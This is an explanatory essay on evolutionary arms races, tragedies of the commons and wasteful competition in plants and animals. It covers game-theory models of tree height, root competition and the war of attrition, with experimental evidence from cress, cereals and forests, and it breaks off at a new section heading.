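# Evolutionary arms races and wasteful escalation in biology

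## How natural selection can reward waste

Natural selection spreads inherited traits through a population when the individuals that carry them leave more surviving offspring than the others do. Light, food, nest sites and mates are usually scarce, so an individual can leave more offspring by taking some of its competitors' share. Traits that help it do this can take a lot of energy and materials to grow. A tree grows a trunk largely to hold its leaves above other trees' leaves, and a stag grows antlers to fight other stags. If every competitor develops the same trait, they may all end up with the same shares as before and be worse off by the resources they put into it. Biologists call this build-up an evolutionary arms race, and they often call the result a tragedy of the commons.

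Natural selection can leave a whole population worse off while favouring the better variant at every step, because it acts on fitness relative to competitors. An organism's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, and each A leaves three surviving offspring while each B leaves two. In the next generation, A makes up 60 per cent. If both types leave half as many, 1.5 for each A and 1 for each B, A still makes up 60 per cent, because its share depends on the ratio between the two numbers, not the total.

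A type's fitness can also depend on which other types are around and how common they are, which biologists call frequency dependence. Population geneticists found that selection can lower a population's average fitness under these conditions, as Van Cleve (2023) recounts in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*. Earlier, the statistician R. A. Fisher had proved a theorem that seemed to imply that selection always raises the average.

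### Two plants and 20 units of light

A small game with invented numbers shows how natural selection can reward waste. Plants suit this game well because the benefit of being tall depends on the heights of nearby plants, as Falster and Westoby (2003) write in *Plant height and evolutionary games*.

Two plants stand side by side, and 20 units of light fall on them. If both are short, each gets 10. If one is tall, it shades the short one and takes 15 units, leaving 5, but it uses 4 units to grow its stem and has 11 left. If both are tall, neither shades the other, so each gets 10 and has 6 left after growing its stem. Each plant turns the light it has left into seeds at a fixed rate.

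| Net income of | beside a short neighbour | beside a tall neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| a short plant | 10 | 5 |
| a tall plant | 11 | 6 |

In both columns, a tall plant does better than a short one, getting 11 rather than 10 beside a short neighbour and 6 rather than 5 beside a tall one. Yet two tall plants get 6 each, while two short ones would each get 10. Game theorists call this pattern of pay-offs the prisoner's dilemma.

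Suppose these plants live in a large population where neighbours meet at random, and let *p* be the fraction that are tall. A tall plant nets 11(1 − *p*) + 6*p* on average, which is 11 − 5*p*, and a short plant nets 10 − 5*p*. Tall plants therefore net one unit more whatever *p* is, and they spread until no short plants remain. As they spread, the population's average net gain, 10 − 4*p*, falls from 10 to 6. Selection for height gets stronger as the average falls, because one unit is a 10 per cent advantage when short plants net 10 and a 20 per cent advantage when the last of them net 5.

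The all-tall population is then stuck. A single short mutant in it earns 5 while everyone else earns 6, so its descendants dwindle. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the term for such a resting point in 1973: an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can invade. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the exact conditions. Write E(X, Y) for the expected pay-off of strategy X against an opponent playing Y. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

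- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that J does worse than I against the common type; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J ties against the common type but does worse when it meets its own kind.

Tall meets the first condition, since a tall plant among tall plants gets 6 and a short invader gets 5. Short fails, since a tall invader among short plants gets 11 and the residents get 10. Neither condition depends on how well the population as a whole does. Maynard Smith made the same point about his model of animal contests, in which the ESS leaves the animals a good deal worse off than the behaviour that would be best for the group.

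### Individual benefit and group benefit

Natural selection can favour tall plants even though two short plants together set more seed than two tall ones, 20 units against 12. Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, splits an individual's success into its share of the local group's output and the size of that output. A plant that grows tall beside a short neighbour cuts the pair's output from 20 units to 16, but raises its own share from a half to eleven sixteenths, so it sets 11 units of seed instead of 10. Selection favours growing tall because the plant bears too little of the group's loss to outweigh the gain from its larger share.

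The result changes if plants tend to grow next to others of their own type. Suppose a plant's neighbour is a copy of itself with probability *r*, perhaps because seeds fall close to the parent, and is otherwise drawn at random. Tall's lead is then 1 − 5*r*, so short wins when *r* exceeds one fifth. This is a simple case of kin selection, which is one of the main reasons real organisms sometimes hold back. The wasteful outcome therefore depends on who competes with whom as well as on the pay-offs.

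The term "tragedy of the commons" comes from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about herders on a shared pasture. Each herder gains the whole value of an extra cow but bears only part of the lost grazing, so each adds cows until the pasture fails. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) defines the biological version as individual competition that reduces the resource competed for and so lowers fitness across the group. Plants competing for light do not fit this definition perfectly, because they do not use up the sun. According to Rankin and colleagues, they instead destroy the low canopy, which exists only while no plant competes for height and which lets plants put their resources into seeds. The researchers compare this to an audience in which the front row stands up and everyone behind has to stand too, for no better view.

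Rankin and colleagues also say that competition is not in itself a tragedy. The tragedy here is that the plants put resources into stems that could have gone into seed. If one plant took all 20 units from its neighbour without using up any resources to do so, and turned them into seed as efficiently as the pair would have, the neighbour would be ruined but the group would lose nothing.

There is decent experimental evidence that plants do worse as a group when all of them are tall. In *Uncovering the genetic basis of competitiveness and the potential for cooperation*, Biernaskie, Garzón-Martínez and colleagues (2025) grew two lines of thale cress, a small weed, bred to be alike except for a dwarfing gene. Grown one to a pot, the tall and dwarf lines did not differ significantly in the number of seed pods. With four plants of the same line to a pot, the dwarfs produced about 23 more pods per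 pot than the tall plants (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 40). The experiment never put a tall plant beside a dwarf, so it did not measure the individual advantage that makes tallness spread.

Vain, Semchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, selected whole plots rather than individual plants. They sowed oat and barley in eight to ten dense plots per crop, harvested each plot as a whole, and sowed the next generation only from the plot with the highest protein yield. After eight generations, both crops yielded more grain and protein than in the first field season, though the gains had slowed, and the plants produced less root. This roughly matches the theory, since roots compete for water and nutrients much as stems compete for light, but straw increased. Compared with registered cultivars grown nearby, which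 help separate the effects of breeding from those of weather, barley improved but oat showed no such trend. Each crop also had only one line of descent, with no line selected plant by plant for comparison, and Vain and colleagues accept that genetic drift or hybrid vigour could account for some of the change. The experiment therefore suggests that selecting individual plants had kept yields lower than they could have been.

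### Arms races

The plant game has one step, from short to tall, while an arms race has a series of steps. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs describe an adaptation in one lineage that changes the selection on another and so produces a counter-adaptation. If the counter-adaptation then changes the selection on the first lineage, and the cycle continues, the result may be a runaway escalation.

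Arms races vary in two independent ways. A race may run between species or within one. It may also be symmetric, where selection favours more of the same trait on both sides, or asymmetric, where the traits are opposed, as in attack and defence.

| | Between species | Within a species |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | trees of different species growing taller in one forest | males evolving to beat other males in competition for mates |
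| **Asymmetric** | cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks | queen and worker ants, over how much to invest in which offspring |

Dawkins and Krebs thought arms races between competing species would rarely matter, because such species tend to diverge and use different resources instead of escalating. Forests seem hard to reconcile with that view, because a tree can hardly switch from light to another resource, and a neighbour of another species shades it just as much as one of its own.

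The idea of an arms race helps explain why many host birds are very good at spotting a cuckoo's egg in the nest but hopeless at spotting a cuckoo chick. The host may be ahead in one part of its race with the cuckoo and behind in another. The difference would be harder to explain if selection perfected each species separately. Which side gets ahead may depend on the stakes, since a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs did not suggest that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

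### What the two sides are pulling on

Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, test for conflict using the "joint phenotype", a trait or outcome that two parties can both affect. The parties are in conflict when a change in the joint phenotype helps one and harms the other, so that selection on the two parties pushes the joint phenotype in opposite directions. In the plant game, the joint phenotype is how the light is divided. When a cheetah chases an impala, it is whether the impala gets caught.

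For the chase, Queller and Strassmann give a simple formula from the modelling literature. If *x* is the cheetah's speed and *y* the impala's, the probability of capture is

*z* = 1 / (1 + e^(*y* − *x*)).

In a simple model of a predator chasing an impala, the chance of capture depends only on the difference in their speeds. When the two are equally fast, the impala gets caught half the time, whether both are slow or very fast. Both species can therefore build more and more muscle without changing how often the impala gets caught.

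The test leaves out a good deal that people loosely call conflict:

- Faster cheetahs may replace slower ones over the generations simply by leaving more cubs. That is competition in Darwin's sense, but it becomes conflict only when two cheetahs go after the same impala, or otherwise contest one outcome.
- A cheetah that could build either more muscle or more brain faces a trade-off inside one body, with no second party.
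- A gene that helps males and harms females is also a trade-off, one that happens to show up in different individuals.
- If one gene pushes a trait past its best value and another gene brings it back, both are under selection towards the same value, so they have nothing to fight about.

### Speed, spending and waste

Writers on arms races often conflate fast evolution, rising investment and waste, and the definitions they use can lead to this confusion. Dawkins and Krebs describe an escalation, while Queller and Strassmann define an arms race by an increased *rate* of reciprocal adaptation, regardless of how much the organisms invest.

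Populations can evolve quickly without their members needing more resources to grow. For example, suppose each of two parasite types can infect only one of two host types. When one host type is common, the parasite that infects it multiplies and makes that host rare. The populations may cycle this way indefinitely, with neither host type needing more resources to grow than the other. *Evolutionary mechanisms underlying bacterial adaptation to the plant environment* (2026), a review of bacteria that live on plants, calls such cycles fluctuating selection and distinguishes them from arms races in which traits keep escalating. It classes both as forms of the Red Queen, Leigh Van Valen's idea of constant evolution in which no one gets ahead.

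From here on, escalation means a rise over evolutionary time in what organisms invest in rivalry. A likely example is newts that make more nerve poison where the local snakes have evolved resistance to it. Waste is different from escalation, and it can continue after evolution has stopped. The all-tall population is no longer changing, but every plant still loses 4 units each generation.

Those 4 units are a waste compared with what the group would yield if all its members invested less, even though each plant would do worse without its stem. Rankin and colleagues recommend measuring a tragedy against the success of a group whose members share the same interests and do what is best for the group. Dybzinski (2017), in *Forest productivity and carbon storage under climate change*, similarly says that real trees put far too much into wood compared with an imaginary tree that evolved without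 height competition. In the game, the benchmark is 10 and the outcome is 6, so the waste is 40 per cent.

Waste in an arms race has to be measured against restraint by everyone, because a side that holds back alone can be destroyed. The birds of Guam had evolved without predators and lost defences that presumably took resources to maintain, and the brown tree snake wiped them out when it was introduced. For a predator and its prey, the fair comparison is with a world in which both are slower by the same amount, where the formula above gives the same number of captures for less muscle.

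An organism's commitment share is the fraction of its available resources that it spends on rivalry. A tall plant among tall plants has an income of 10 and spends 4 on its stem, so its share is 0.4. "Total commitment" means a share near one. In this example the share equals the waste because the stem does nothing except compete. If a tall stem also scattered seeds more widely, some of the spending would benefit the group and the waste would be smaller.

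The game also suggests what could raise the share of income that plants spend on stems. Suppose a tall plant takes *g* units of light from a short neighbour, where *g* was 5 in the example. Growing tall is then better than staying short against either neighbour whenever the stem uses less than *g* units. So with *g* = 5, selection can favour a stem that takes up to half of a plant's income of 10. If the taller plant took all the light, *g* would be 10, and a stem that used nearly the whole income would still spread, leaving a population of tall plants with almost nothing for seed. But the game allows only two heights and fixes the amount of income a stem uses, so it can't be used to predict where plants would stop if they were free to grow a little taller each generation.

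## Why trees grow trunks

The two-plant game allowed only one size of stem, so it could not show where a race for height would end. The end point depends on how much light a tree gains from one more metre of trunk and how much of its resources that metre uses. Biologists have modelled this balance since the early 1980s.

### What leaves do to the light

A leaf absorbs part of the light that falls on it and lets the rest through. If every layer of leaves lets through the same fraction, light fades exponentially on its way down, a relation known as Beer's law:

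*I* = *I*₀ e^(−*kL*).

Here *I*₀ is full sunlight, *L* is the number of leaf layers overhead (leaf area divided by the ground area below it), and *k* measures how much light one layer stops. Dybzinski, Farrior and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategy Carbon Allocation to Foliage, Wood, and Fine Roots*, set *k* at 0.5 in a model of competing forest trees. At that value, 61 per cent of the light passes through one layer, 37 per cent through two and about 14 per cent through four. With their values for a temperate broadleaf tree, a leaf under about five layers gets 8 per cent of full sun and takes in only just enough carbon to replace what the tree uses to build and maintain it.

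A leaf that rises past one layer of its neighbours' leaves gets 65 per cent more light. If the neighbours rise by the same amount, the leaf is as shaded as before and gains nothing. Westoby and colleagues (2002), reviewing the main ways plant species differ, describe the race as a series of small invasions. A plant that puts a little of its growth into stem can invade a stand of plants with leaves close to the ground, a slightly taller plant can then invade that stand, and so on.

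Some plants adjust their height to their neighbours as they grow. Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand* describes an experiment by Nagashima and Hikosaka, who raised and lowered potted plants of *Chenopodium album*, a common weed, in a dense outdoor stand. The raised plants grew taller more slowly and stayed about level with their neighbours, although standing higher could have brought them more light. Stem thickness also changed, which suggests that plants trade height against stability.

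### What a trunk costs

A tree has to build its trunk, keep the living part of it alive and pull water up through it. The resources this takes increase faster than the tree's height. *Competition for Water and Light in Closed-Canopy Forests* (Farrior, Dybzinski and colleagues, 2013) uses scaling rules in which a tree's height grows roughly with the square root of its trunk diameter, its crown area with the 1.5th power and its wood with the 2.5th power. The amount of wood per square metre of crown therefore grows with the square of height, so a tree twice as tall has four times as much wood for each square metre of crown, while the sunlight on that square metre stays the same.

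At some height, building and maintaining a tree must use up all the energy its leaves capture. Thomas Givnish estimated this break-even height in work that Westoby and colleagues discuss. He had earlier modelled forest herbs in *On the Adaptive Significance of Leaf Height in Forest Herbs* (1982). A taller herb escapes more of its neighbours' shade but has to put more of its growth into stem, so the evolutionarily stable height is greater where herbs grow more densely.

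### Where the race stops

A small model with invented numbers shows how the gain and the cost settle a tree's height. Suppose a tree of height *h* stands among neighbours of height *H*, and its net gain is

*A*[1 + *s*(*h* − *H*)] − *ch*²/2.

*A* is the amount of resources a tree takes in when it is level with its neighbours, and *s* is the fraction by which this intake rises for each metre the tree stands above them. The last term is the amount of resources the trunk uses, which grows with the square of the tree's height.

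One more metre adds about *As* to a tree's income and *ch* to its costs. Taller trees therefore spread until *ch* equals *As*, at a height of *As*/*c*. By then every tree is the same height, so the advantage *s*(*h* − *H*) is zero and each tree has the income *A* it would have had if all had stayed short. The break-even height, where the cost *ch*²/2 equals the income *A*, is √(2*A*/*c*). With *A* = 100 and *c* = 0.2, that is 31.6 metres.

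| Advantage per metre (*s*) | Stable height | Trunk costs, out of an income of 100 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 15 m | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.05 | 25 m | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.06 | 30 m | 90 | 10 |

The share of income that goes into the trunk is *As*²/2*c*, so it grows with the square of *s*. Raising the advantage of a metre from 5 to 6 per cent makes the trees only 5 metres taller but removes almost three quarters of the income they had left for seed. If *s* exceeds about 0.063, selection favours a height above the break-even height, and the stand can no longer support itself. The share also grows with *A*, so in this model trees on good soil put a larger share of their income into competing for height than trees on poor soil.

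Treating the advantage of height as a straight line is reasonable only for small differences in height. It would give a tree much shorter than its neighbours a negative income, and a tree far above them would keep gaining with every metre even though nothing shades it any more. The straight line still works for judging whether a slightly taller mutant spreads, because that depends on small differences.

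David King built a fuller model in *The Adaptive Significance of Tree Height* (1990), in which the stable strategy is to stop growing before reaching the break-even height. Stopping short may still leave little for seed. In the simple model above, trees that stop at 87 per cent of the break-even height (which requires an *s* of 0.055) spend 76 per cent of their income on their trunks, because the amount a trunk requires rises with the square of its height. King tested his model on forest yield tables, which list the height and timber volume of stands at successive ages and so show how wood production changes as a stand gets taller. The tables mostly describe plantations and other stands of one species and one age, where neighbours really are about the same height, so they are a poor guide to mixed forest.

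How steeply the advantage rises with height also depends on whose light a taller plant takes. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* reproduces an example by Caroline Farrior in which plants share all their light, and taller types invade one after another until the whole community has no resources left for reproduction. Farrior then gives each plant some light of its own, as if it held a small territory. A plant's extra height now partly shades its own leaves, so growing taller brings half the benefit, and the race stops while the plants can still reproduce. They still reproduce only a fraction as much as they could if none competed. Halving *s* from 0.06 to 0.03 in the simple model has much the same effect.

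These models have a single winning height, yet full-grown plants at one site can range from a centimetre to more than 50 metres. Lindh, Falster and colleagues (2018), in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution*, note that only one model in Falster and Westoby's review, by Iwasa and colleagues, produced a stable mixture of heights. It does so only if the resources needed to hold up leaves increase at an accelerating rate with height.

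Westoby and colleagues also stress that the race for height keeps restarting. When a storm or fire opens the canopy, fast-growing species with light wood become the tallest first. Their trunks tend to be weaker and to rot sooner, so species with more durable trunks become the tallest later, when the fast growers above them collapse. A species can persist if it gathers enough resources at any stage to compete after the next disturbance, and some species live in the shade instead.

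### Growing up under a canopy

Dybzinski and colleagues model competition between trees and include the years a tree takes to reach the canopy. In their model, a young tree lives in the shade until it is as tall as the shortest canopy trees, and only canopy trees set seed. About 3.8 per cent of shaded trees die each year, compared with 1.3 per cent of canopy trees, so a tree that grows slowly is more likely to die before it can reproduce. At the death rate for shaded trees, a sapling that needs 50 years to reach the canopy has about a 15 per cent chance of living that long. One that grows a quarter faster needs 40 years and has about a 22 per cent chance.

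Each tree divides its carbon among leaves, wood, seed and fine roots, the thin roots that take up nitrogen. The soil releases nitrogen at a fixed rate, and trees get it in proportion to their fine roots. A tree that grows twice as many fine roots as a neighbour gets twice as much nitrogen, which it can use to build more leaves. If all the trees double their fine roots, none gets any more nitrogen.

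Dybzinski and colleagues look for a stable strategy, meaning a way of dividing carbon that no other type of tree can invade. They model an endless forest in which every tree divides its carbon the same way, and let the mix of tree sizes settle. These resident trees determine how tall a sapling must grow to reach the sun, how dark it is below the canopy, and how much nitrogen each gram of root brings in. They then add a very rare type that divides its carbon differently, which spreads if it would leave more successful offspring than the residents do.

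The winning trees grow as many leaves as their nitrogen allows, up to the point where the lowest leaf uses as much carbon as it gains. This number of leaves also maximises growth when all the trees are alike, but the trees' split of carbon between fine roots and wood does not. If every tree grew fewer fine roots, each would take up the same amount of nitrogen and could put the leftover carbon into wood. But a mutant with more roots would then take nitrogen from its neighbours and spread.

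Dybzinski and colleagues attribute the difference between leaves and roots to how much neighbours overlap. Tree crowns in a closed forest hardly overlap, presumably because branches that reach into a neighbour break in storms. Each tree therefore has its own patch of overhead light. Roots mingle freely, so a tree can gain by growing a new root beside a neighbour's and taking nitrogen the neighbour would have got.

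Judged by growth, these trees put too little carbon into wood, because competition below ground uses up carbon that could have gone into it. Trees could still make too much wood compared with seed, but the model cannot measure that waste because it fixes the amount of carbon that goes into seed at about 35 grams a year per square metre of crown.

Dybzinski and colleagues compared their model's predictions with measurements from 152 forest stands, mostly temperate, that they had not used to build it. As predicted, stands that put a larger fraction of their growth into wood put a smaller fraction into fine roots, while the fraction in leaves varied independently of both. The model predicted the total amounts less well. It predicts that more productive forests grow fewer fine roots, but the measurements show the opposite. It also predicts no fine roots on the richest soils, which the researchers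 call obviously wrong and attribute to the model's omission of water and other nutrients.

The match on fractions is encouraging but not strong evidence that rivalry explains how trees divide their carbon. Dybzinski later built a forest model in which he could switch competition on or off. Both versions predicted changes in the same direction as nitrogen, carbon dioxide or the length of the growing season increased. The predicted amounts differed, by a factor of two to five for leaf growth over longer seasons. Someone could therefore fit a model without rivalry to forest data and see nothing wrong. Amounts are the better test, and the 2011 model predicted them less well than it predicted fractions.

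In five very productive forest stands, wood above ground made up between 53 and 76 per cent of the year's growth. In the stand with the highest share, this was 1,299 of 1,711 grams of carbon per square metre. These values are higher than average, and they are only a rough guide to the commitment share because they leave out the carbon that trees burn to keep living wood alive and include branches that a tree would need even if it stood alone.

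### Other reasons to be tall, and the limits to height

Light may not be the only reason trees grow trunks, since height can also lift leaves away from grazing animals and ground fires. Lindh and colleagues think this could account for perhaps 10 metres, and trees in most forests are much taller. Their estimate is a passing judgement, not a result of their model, though it is hard to think of a grazing animal that a tree would need to grow 40 metres to escape.

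Height also helps to spread seeds. In a wind of three metres a second, a seed that sinks at one metre a second lands about 30 metres away if it falls from 10 metres up, and 90 metres away from 30. But a plant can raise its seeds without raising its leaves, as a dandelion does, and a thin stalk takes much less material than a trunk that holds up a crown. Trees grow trunks mainly for light. Climbing plants are evidence of this, because they use other plants' trunks to get their leaves into the sun, and they would hardly need to if height brought no light. Dispersal probably adds to the value of a trunk, and to the extent that it does, less of the trunk is waste.

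Water transport sets a physical limit on tree height. To lift water against gravity, a tree needs about one more atmosphere of suction for every 10 metres of height, and friction in the vessels adds to that. If the suction gets too strong, air bubbles can form and block the flow. Biologists have argued over whether water transport or the upkeep of living wood limits the height of trees. Westoby and colleagues doubt that this argument will do much to explain why species differ. How much a tree gains by growing taller depends on its neighbours, so we should not expect selection to push every species to the greatest height its physiology allows. And if water transport alone were holding a species back, selection would favour trees that put more resources into their vessels and less into something else, until several limits applied at once.

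Wind can bring down a tall tree or force it to grow a thicker trunk, which amounts to a higher *c* in the simple model. Growing tall may have less obvious drawbacks too. Lindh and colleagues modelled the evolution of crown shape and found strong selection for top-heavy trees, with most of their leaves near the top. The extra wood alone did not stop this trend, which stopped only when the model included the lower branches that a top-heavy tree sheds as it grows. The stable crowns were far from the shape that would have maximized the forest's production.

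### Shorter plants and larger harvests

If plants grow tall mainly to compete with each other, a stand of shorter plants should yield more. Biernaskie and colleagues found results that fit this in thale cress, where dwarf plants produced more seed pods than tall plants when crowded. Pods from both lines held about 46 seeds, so the crowded dwarfs probably produced more seed too. Grown alone, the dwarfs averaged 12.9 fewer pods than the tall plants, but the margin of error was wide (from 35.8 fewer to 9.9 more). The experiment used about a hundred small pots, and the four plants in each crowded pot were only a centimetre apart.

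Whether the stems caused the difference is less clear. Thale cress first grows as a flat rosette of leaves, and Biernaskie and colleagues think plants are more likely to shade each other at that stage. The dwarfing gene also makes the rosette more compact. When grown alone, the dwarfs did no better than the tall plants, as they should have if they had simply turned the material they saved on stems into seed. The experiment is good evidence that a competitive type of plant can lower the yield of a group, but weaker evidence that height itself does so.

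The same researchers also grew 484 more varied lines. Among those without the dwarfing gene, lines that grew taller when alone tended to be more competitive, but the correlation was only about 0.25.

Cereals offer evidence on a far larger scale. During the Green Revolution, the rise in harvests that began around the 1960s, breeders introduced dwarfing genes into wheat and rice. Biernaskie and colleagues attribute part of the gain in yield to reduced competition among the shorter plants. Short stems are also less likely to fall over under a heavy head of grain, so it is unclear from the yields alone how much the reduced competition contributed.

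Work on wheat suggests that breeders did reduce competition between plants. For *Breeding in winter wheat (Triticum aestivum L.) can be further progressed* (2025), Manntschke, Hempel and colleagues grew 200 wheats, most of them German varieties registered between 1966 and 2016, in mixed stands at low and high density. Every plant had its own pot, so only the shoots competed. They counted a variety as competitive if its weight, relative to the average, was higher in the crowded stand than in the sparse one.

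Newer wheat varieties were less competitive, and the trend accounted for 61 per cent of the variation. That figure probably overstates the fit a little, because Manntschke and colleagues fitted the trend to averages of ten varieties, which smooths out differences between varieties. Modern wheat still responds to crowding. Shoots were typically 25 per cent longer in the dense stand than in the sparse one, although the plants weighed less than half as much.

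### Do roots show the same waste?

Roots might seem a poor candidate for an arms race, because no root puts another in the shade. They can still compete wastefully. Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016), in *On strategies of plant behaviour*, separate the two things a plant gains from an extra root: nutrients that no plant would otherwise have taken up, and nutrients that would have gone to a neighbour. The group benefits only from the first kind. If *N* plants share the soil, each plant should stop adding roots when

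(1/*N*) × (uptake added by one more root) + ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × (average uptake per root) = cost of a root.

A plant growing alone stops adding roots when the last one gathers only as many resources as it uses. When many plants share the soil, they keep adding roots until the average root gathers only as much as it uses, leaving no surplus.

Suppose total uptake is ten times the square root of the number of roots, and growing each root uses one unit. A single plant grows 25 roots, takes up 50 units and has 25 left. Two plants in the same soil grow about 56 roots between them, take up 75 units and have about 19 left, which is less than one plant would have alone. A very large number of plants would grow 100 roots in all, take up 100 units and have nothing left.

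Morris, Lundberg and Brown model a contest for height by giving bigger plants a disproportionate share of the resource. They also let the number of plants increase until each has only just enough to survive. Suppose a plot supplies 100 units of the resource and a plant needs one to survive. Without competition, the plot could support 100 plants. If each plant's share is proportional to the amount it uses to compete, the plot supports 10 plants, which together use 90 units competing. If shares are proportional to the square of that amount, the plot supports about two plants, which together use 98. This may partly explain why a forest has a few large trees instead of many small plants.

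The usual evidence for waste below ground is a 2001 soybean experiment by Gersani and colleagues. According to the University of Texas at Austin summary, they grew plants in either separate or shared pots, with the same resources per plant. Plants that shared a pot grew more fine roots and produced less seed, as the theory predicts. Critics, including Hess and de Kroon in 2007, objected that a plant in a shared pot also has more soil to spread its roots through. Plants tend to grow more roots when they have more room, even without a neighbour. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary the neighbours and the volume of soil independently.

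Later results are mixed. *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground* reports an experiment with *Plantago*, a plantain, and *Festuca*, a grass. Beside the grass, the plantain quickly grew far more roots than ordinary competition for nutrients would predict, and it outcompeted the grass. But it did not overproduce roots to the same extent among other plantains. This fits poorly with the simple root game, which predicts that plants waste resources just as readily when competing with their own species. Plants may respond to how densely their neighbours' roots already fill the soil, which could explain the difference because the grass had denser roots.

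Some genetic evidence does support the case for wasteful roots. Biernaskie and colleagues traced part of the variation in competitiveness among their thale cress lines to a stretch of chromosome 4, where one of the candidate genes affects side root growth. An earlier study had linked a gene on chromosome 3 to smaller root investment and weaker competitiveness. I think the case for wasteful roots is plausible but less secure than the case for wasteful stems.

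Many productive forests run short of water for part of the year, which is another puzzle for theory. In the simplest models of competition for water, Farrior and colleagues explain, plants with more roots keep invading until they use everything they produce to take up water and can no longer sustain a community.

Their own model divides the growing season into wet periods, when trees have all the water they can use and light limits them, and dry periods, when trees get water in proportion to their roots. Extra roots help a tree only in the dry periods. Competition for water can therefore use up the carbon trees gain while water is short, but not the carbon they gain in the wet periods, which they can still put into leaves, wood and seed.

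Farrior and colleagues predict that if wet periods last longer, trees will grow fewer fine roots and more leaves and wood. If dry periods become less dry but last just as long, trees will grow more fine roots, while leaves and wood stay the same, because the trees will put the whole gain into competing for water. The researchers expect something similar as carbon dioxide rises. Trees will be able to fix more carbon with the same water during dry periods, but competition will lead them to put that carbon into fine roots, which soon die and decay, so the forest will store little of it for long.

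## How much a contest makes its contestants spend

A tree slightly shorter than its neighbours still gets some light, but in many animal contests the winner takes the territory or mate and the loser gets nothing. Three mathematical models predict how much contestants will spend in contests like these. The models differ in when the contestants spend and in how reliably the bigger spender wins.

Let *V* be the value of the prize, measured in the same units as the spending. Dissipation is the contestants' total spending divided by *V*. When it is above one, which economists call overdissipation, the contestants have spent more than the prize is worth and, as a group, would have done better to forgo it.

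### Outlasting a rival

In Maynard Smith's war of attrition, two animals display at each other without fighting until one gives up. The animals are equally matched, the prize has the same value, *V*, to both, and neither knows how long the other will last. Displaying uses time and energy, and each animal has a limit on how much it will spend. Both stop displaying when the first one reaches its limit and leaves. If *V* is 100 and the limits are 30 and 50, both spend 30, so the loser ends up with −30 and the winner with 70.

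No single limit is stable. If every animal has a limit of 30, each wins half its contests and nets 20 on average, but a mutant with a limit of 31 wins every time and nets 70, so higher limits spread. Once the common limit is above 50, animals that compete lose on average, and a mutant that leaves at once does better because it breaks even.

A stable population needs a mixture of limits that all do equally well. Suppose an animal has already spent *x* and its opponent is still there. Staying a little longer uses a further small amount, *dx*, and brings in *V* if the opponent leaves in that time. Long and short limits do equally well only if the opponent's chance of leaving is always exactly *dx*/*V*. Let *S*(*x*) be the fraction of animals with limits above *x*. Then

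*dS*/*dx* = −*S*/*V*, which gives *S*(*x*) = e^(−*x*/*V*).

The animals' cost limits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *V*, the value of the prize. When the prize is worth 100, about 37 per cent of animals would continue to a cost of 100 and 14 per cent to a cost of 200. Maynard Smith points out that the population could contain animals with different fixed limits, or animals that each vary their limit from one contest to the next.

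The contest ends at the lower of the two limits. The chance that both animals are still there after each has spent *x* is *S*(*x*)², or e^(−2*x*/*V*), so each animal spends *V*/2 on average, and together they spend *V*. Dissipation is therefore one, and the average net gain is zero. Individual contests vary widely. The two animals together spend more than the prize is worth in 37 per cent of them, and the winner alone does in 14 per cent.

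To be an ESS, the mixture also has to resist invasion. Any fixed limit *m* earns zero against the mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself, so the mixture must do better against *m* than *m* does against itself. The mixture earns 2*V*e^(−*m*/*V*) − *V* against *m*, while two animals that both have the limit *m* earn an average of *V*/2 − *m* each. The mixture's lead is smallest, at 0.19*V*, when *m* is about 0.69*V*, so no fixed limit can invade. Later work showed that this mixture is the only ESS, as *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) recounts.

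Animals can have an average net gain of zero without starving, because Maynard Smith defines *V* as the difference between winning and losing, not as everything the winner has. Suppose the winner of a territory raises four chicks and the loser raises three in a poorer place nearby. *V* is then one chick. Each bird spends half a chick's worth of effort on average, out of an expected 3.5, so together the birds use up the whole prize but only a seventh of their expected reproduction. If the loser had nowhere else to breed, *V* would be four chicks, and the birds would on average spend all their expected reproduction.

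Real contests partly match the model. Maynard Smith cites Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied widely in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. The model predicts both results, the second because an animal that showed it was about to leave would let its rival hold on and win. Fights between bowl and doily spiders of the same size fit less well, because their durations do not follow an exponential distribution. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (2017) gives two possible reasons: the spiders may assess their opponents, or the cost of fighting may not rise steadily with time.

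Contestants waste less when some value the prize more than others do, for example because they are hungrier. *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information* (Metzger, 2011) discusses a version in which each animal knows only what the prize is worth to itself. If these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an animal with value *v* should give up once it has spent −ln(1 − *v*) − *v*. That is 0.19 for an animal with a value of 0.5 and 1.40 for one at 0.9. The animal with the higher value always wins. On average the two animals spend a total of one third, while the prize is worth two thirds to the winner, so dissipation is only a half. As the values become more alike, behaviour approaches the exponential mixture again. Metzger doubts that a population would reliably settle on the rule for differing values, because a small change in the mix of values can change the best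 spending limit for every animal.

Two identical animals can also avoid spending anything if both can see a difference in their positions. Suppose the first to arrive is prepared to spend more than *V* and the second leaves at once. Neither spends anything, and each gains *V*/2 on average. An animal that ignores the order of arrival and follows the exponential mixture nets less than 0.37*V*, so its strategy cannot invade. Maynard Smith's example comes from hamadryas baboons. A male that had watched another male pair up with a female left the couple alone, even when the experimenter swapped the same two males' roles with a second female. However, contests settled purely by convention may be rare. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think that owners usually win because they fight better or value the prize more.

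### Arms paid for in advance

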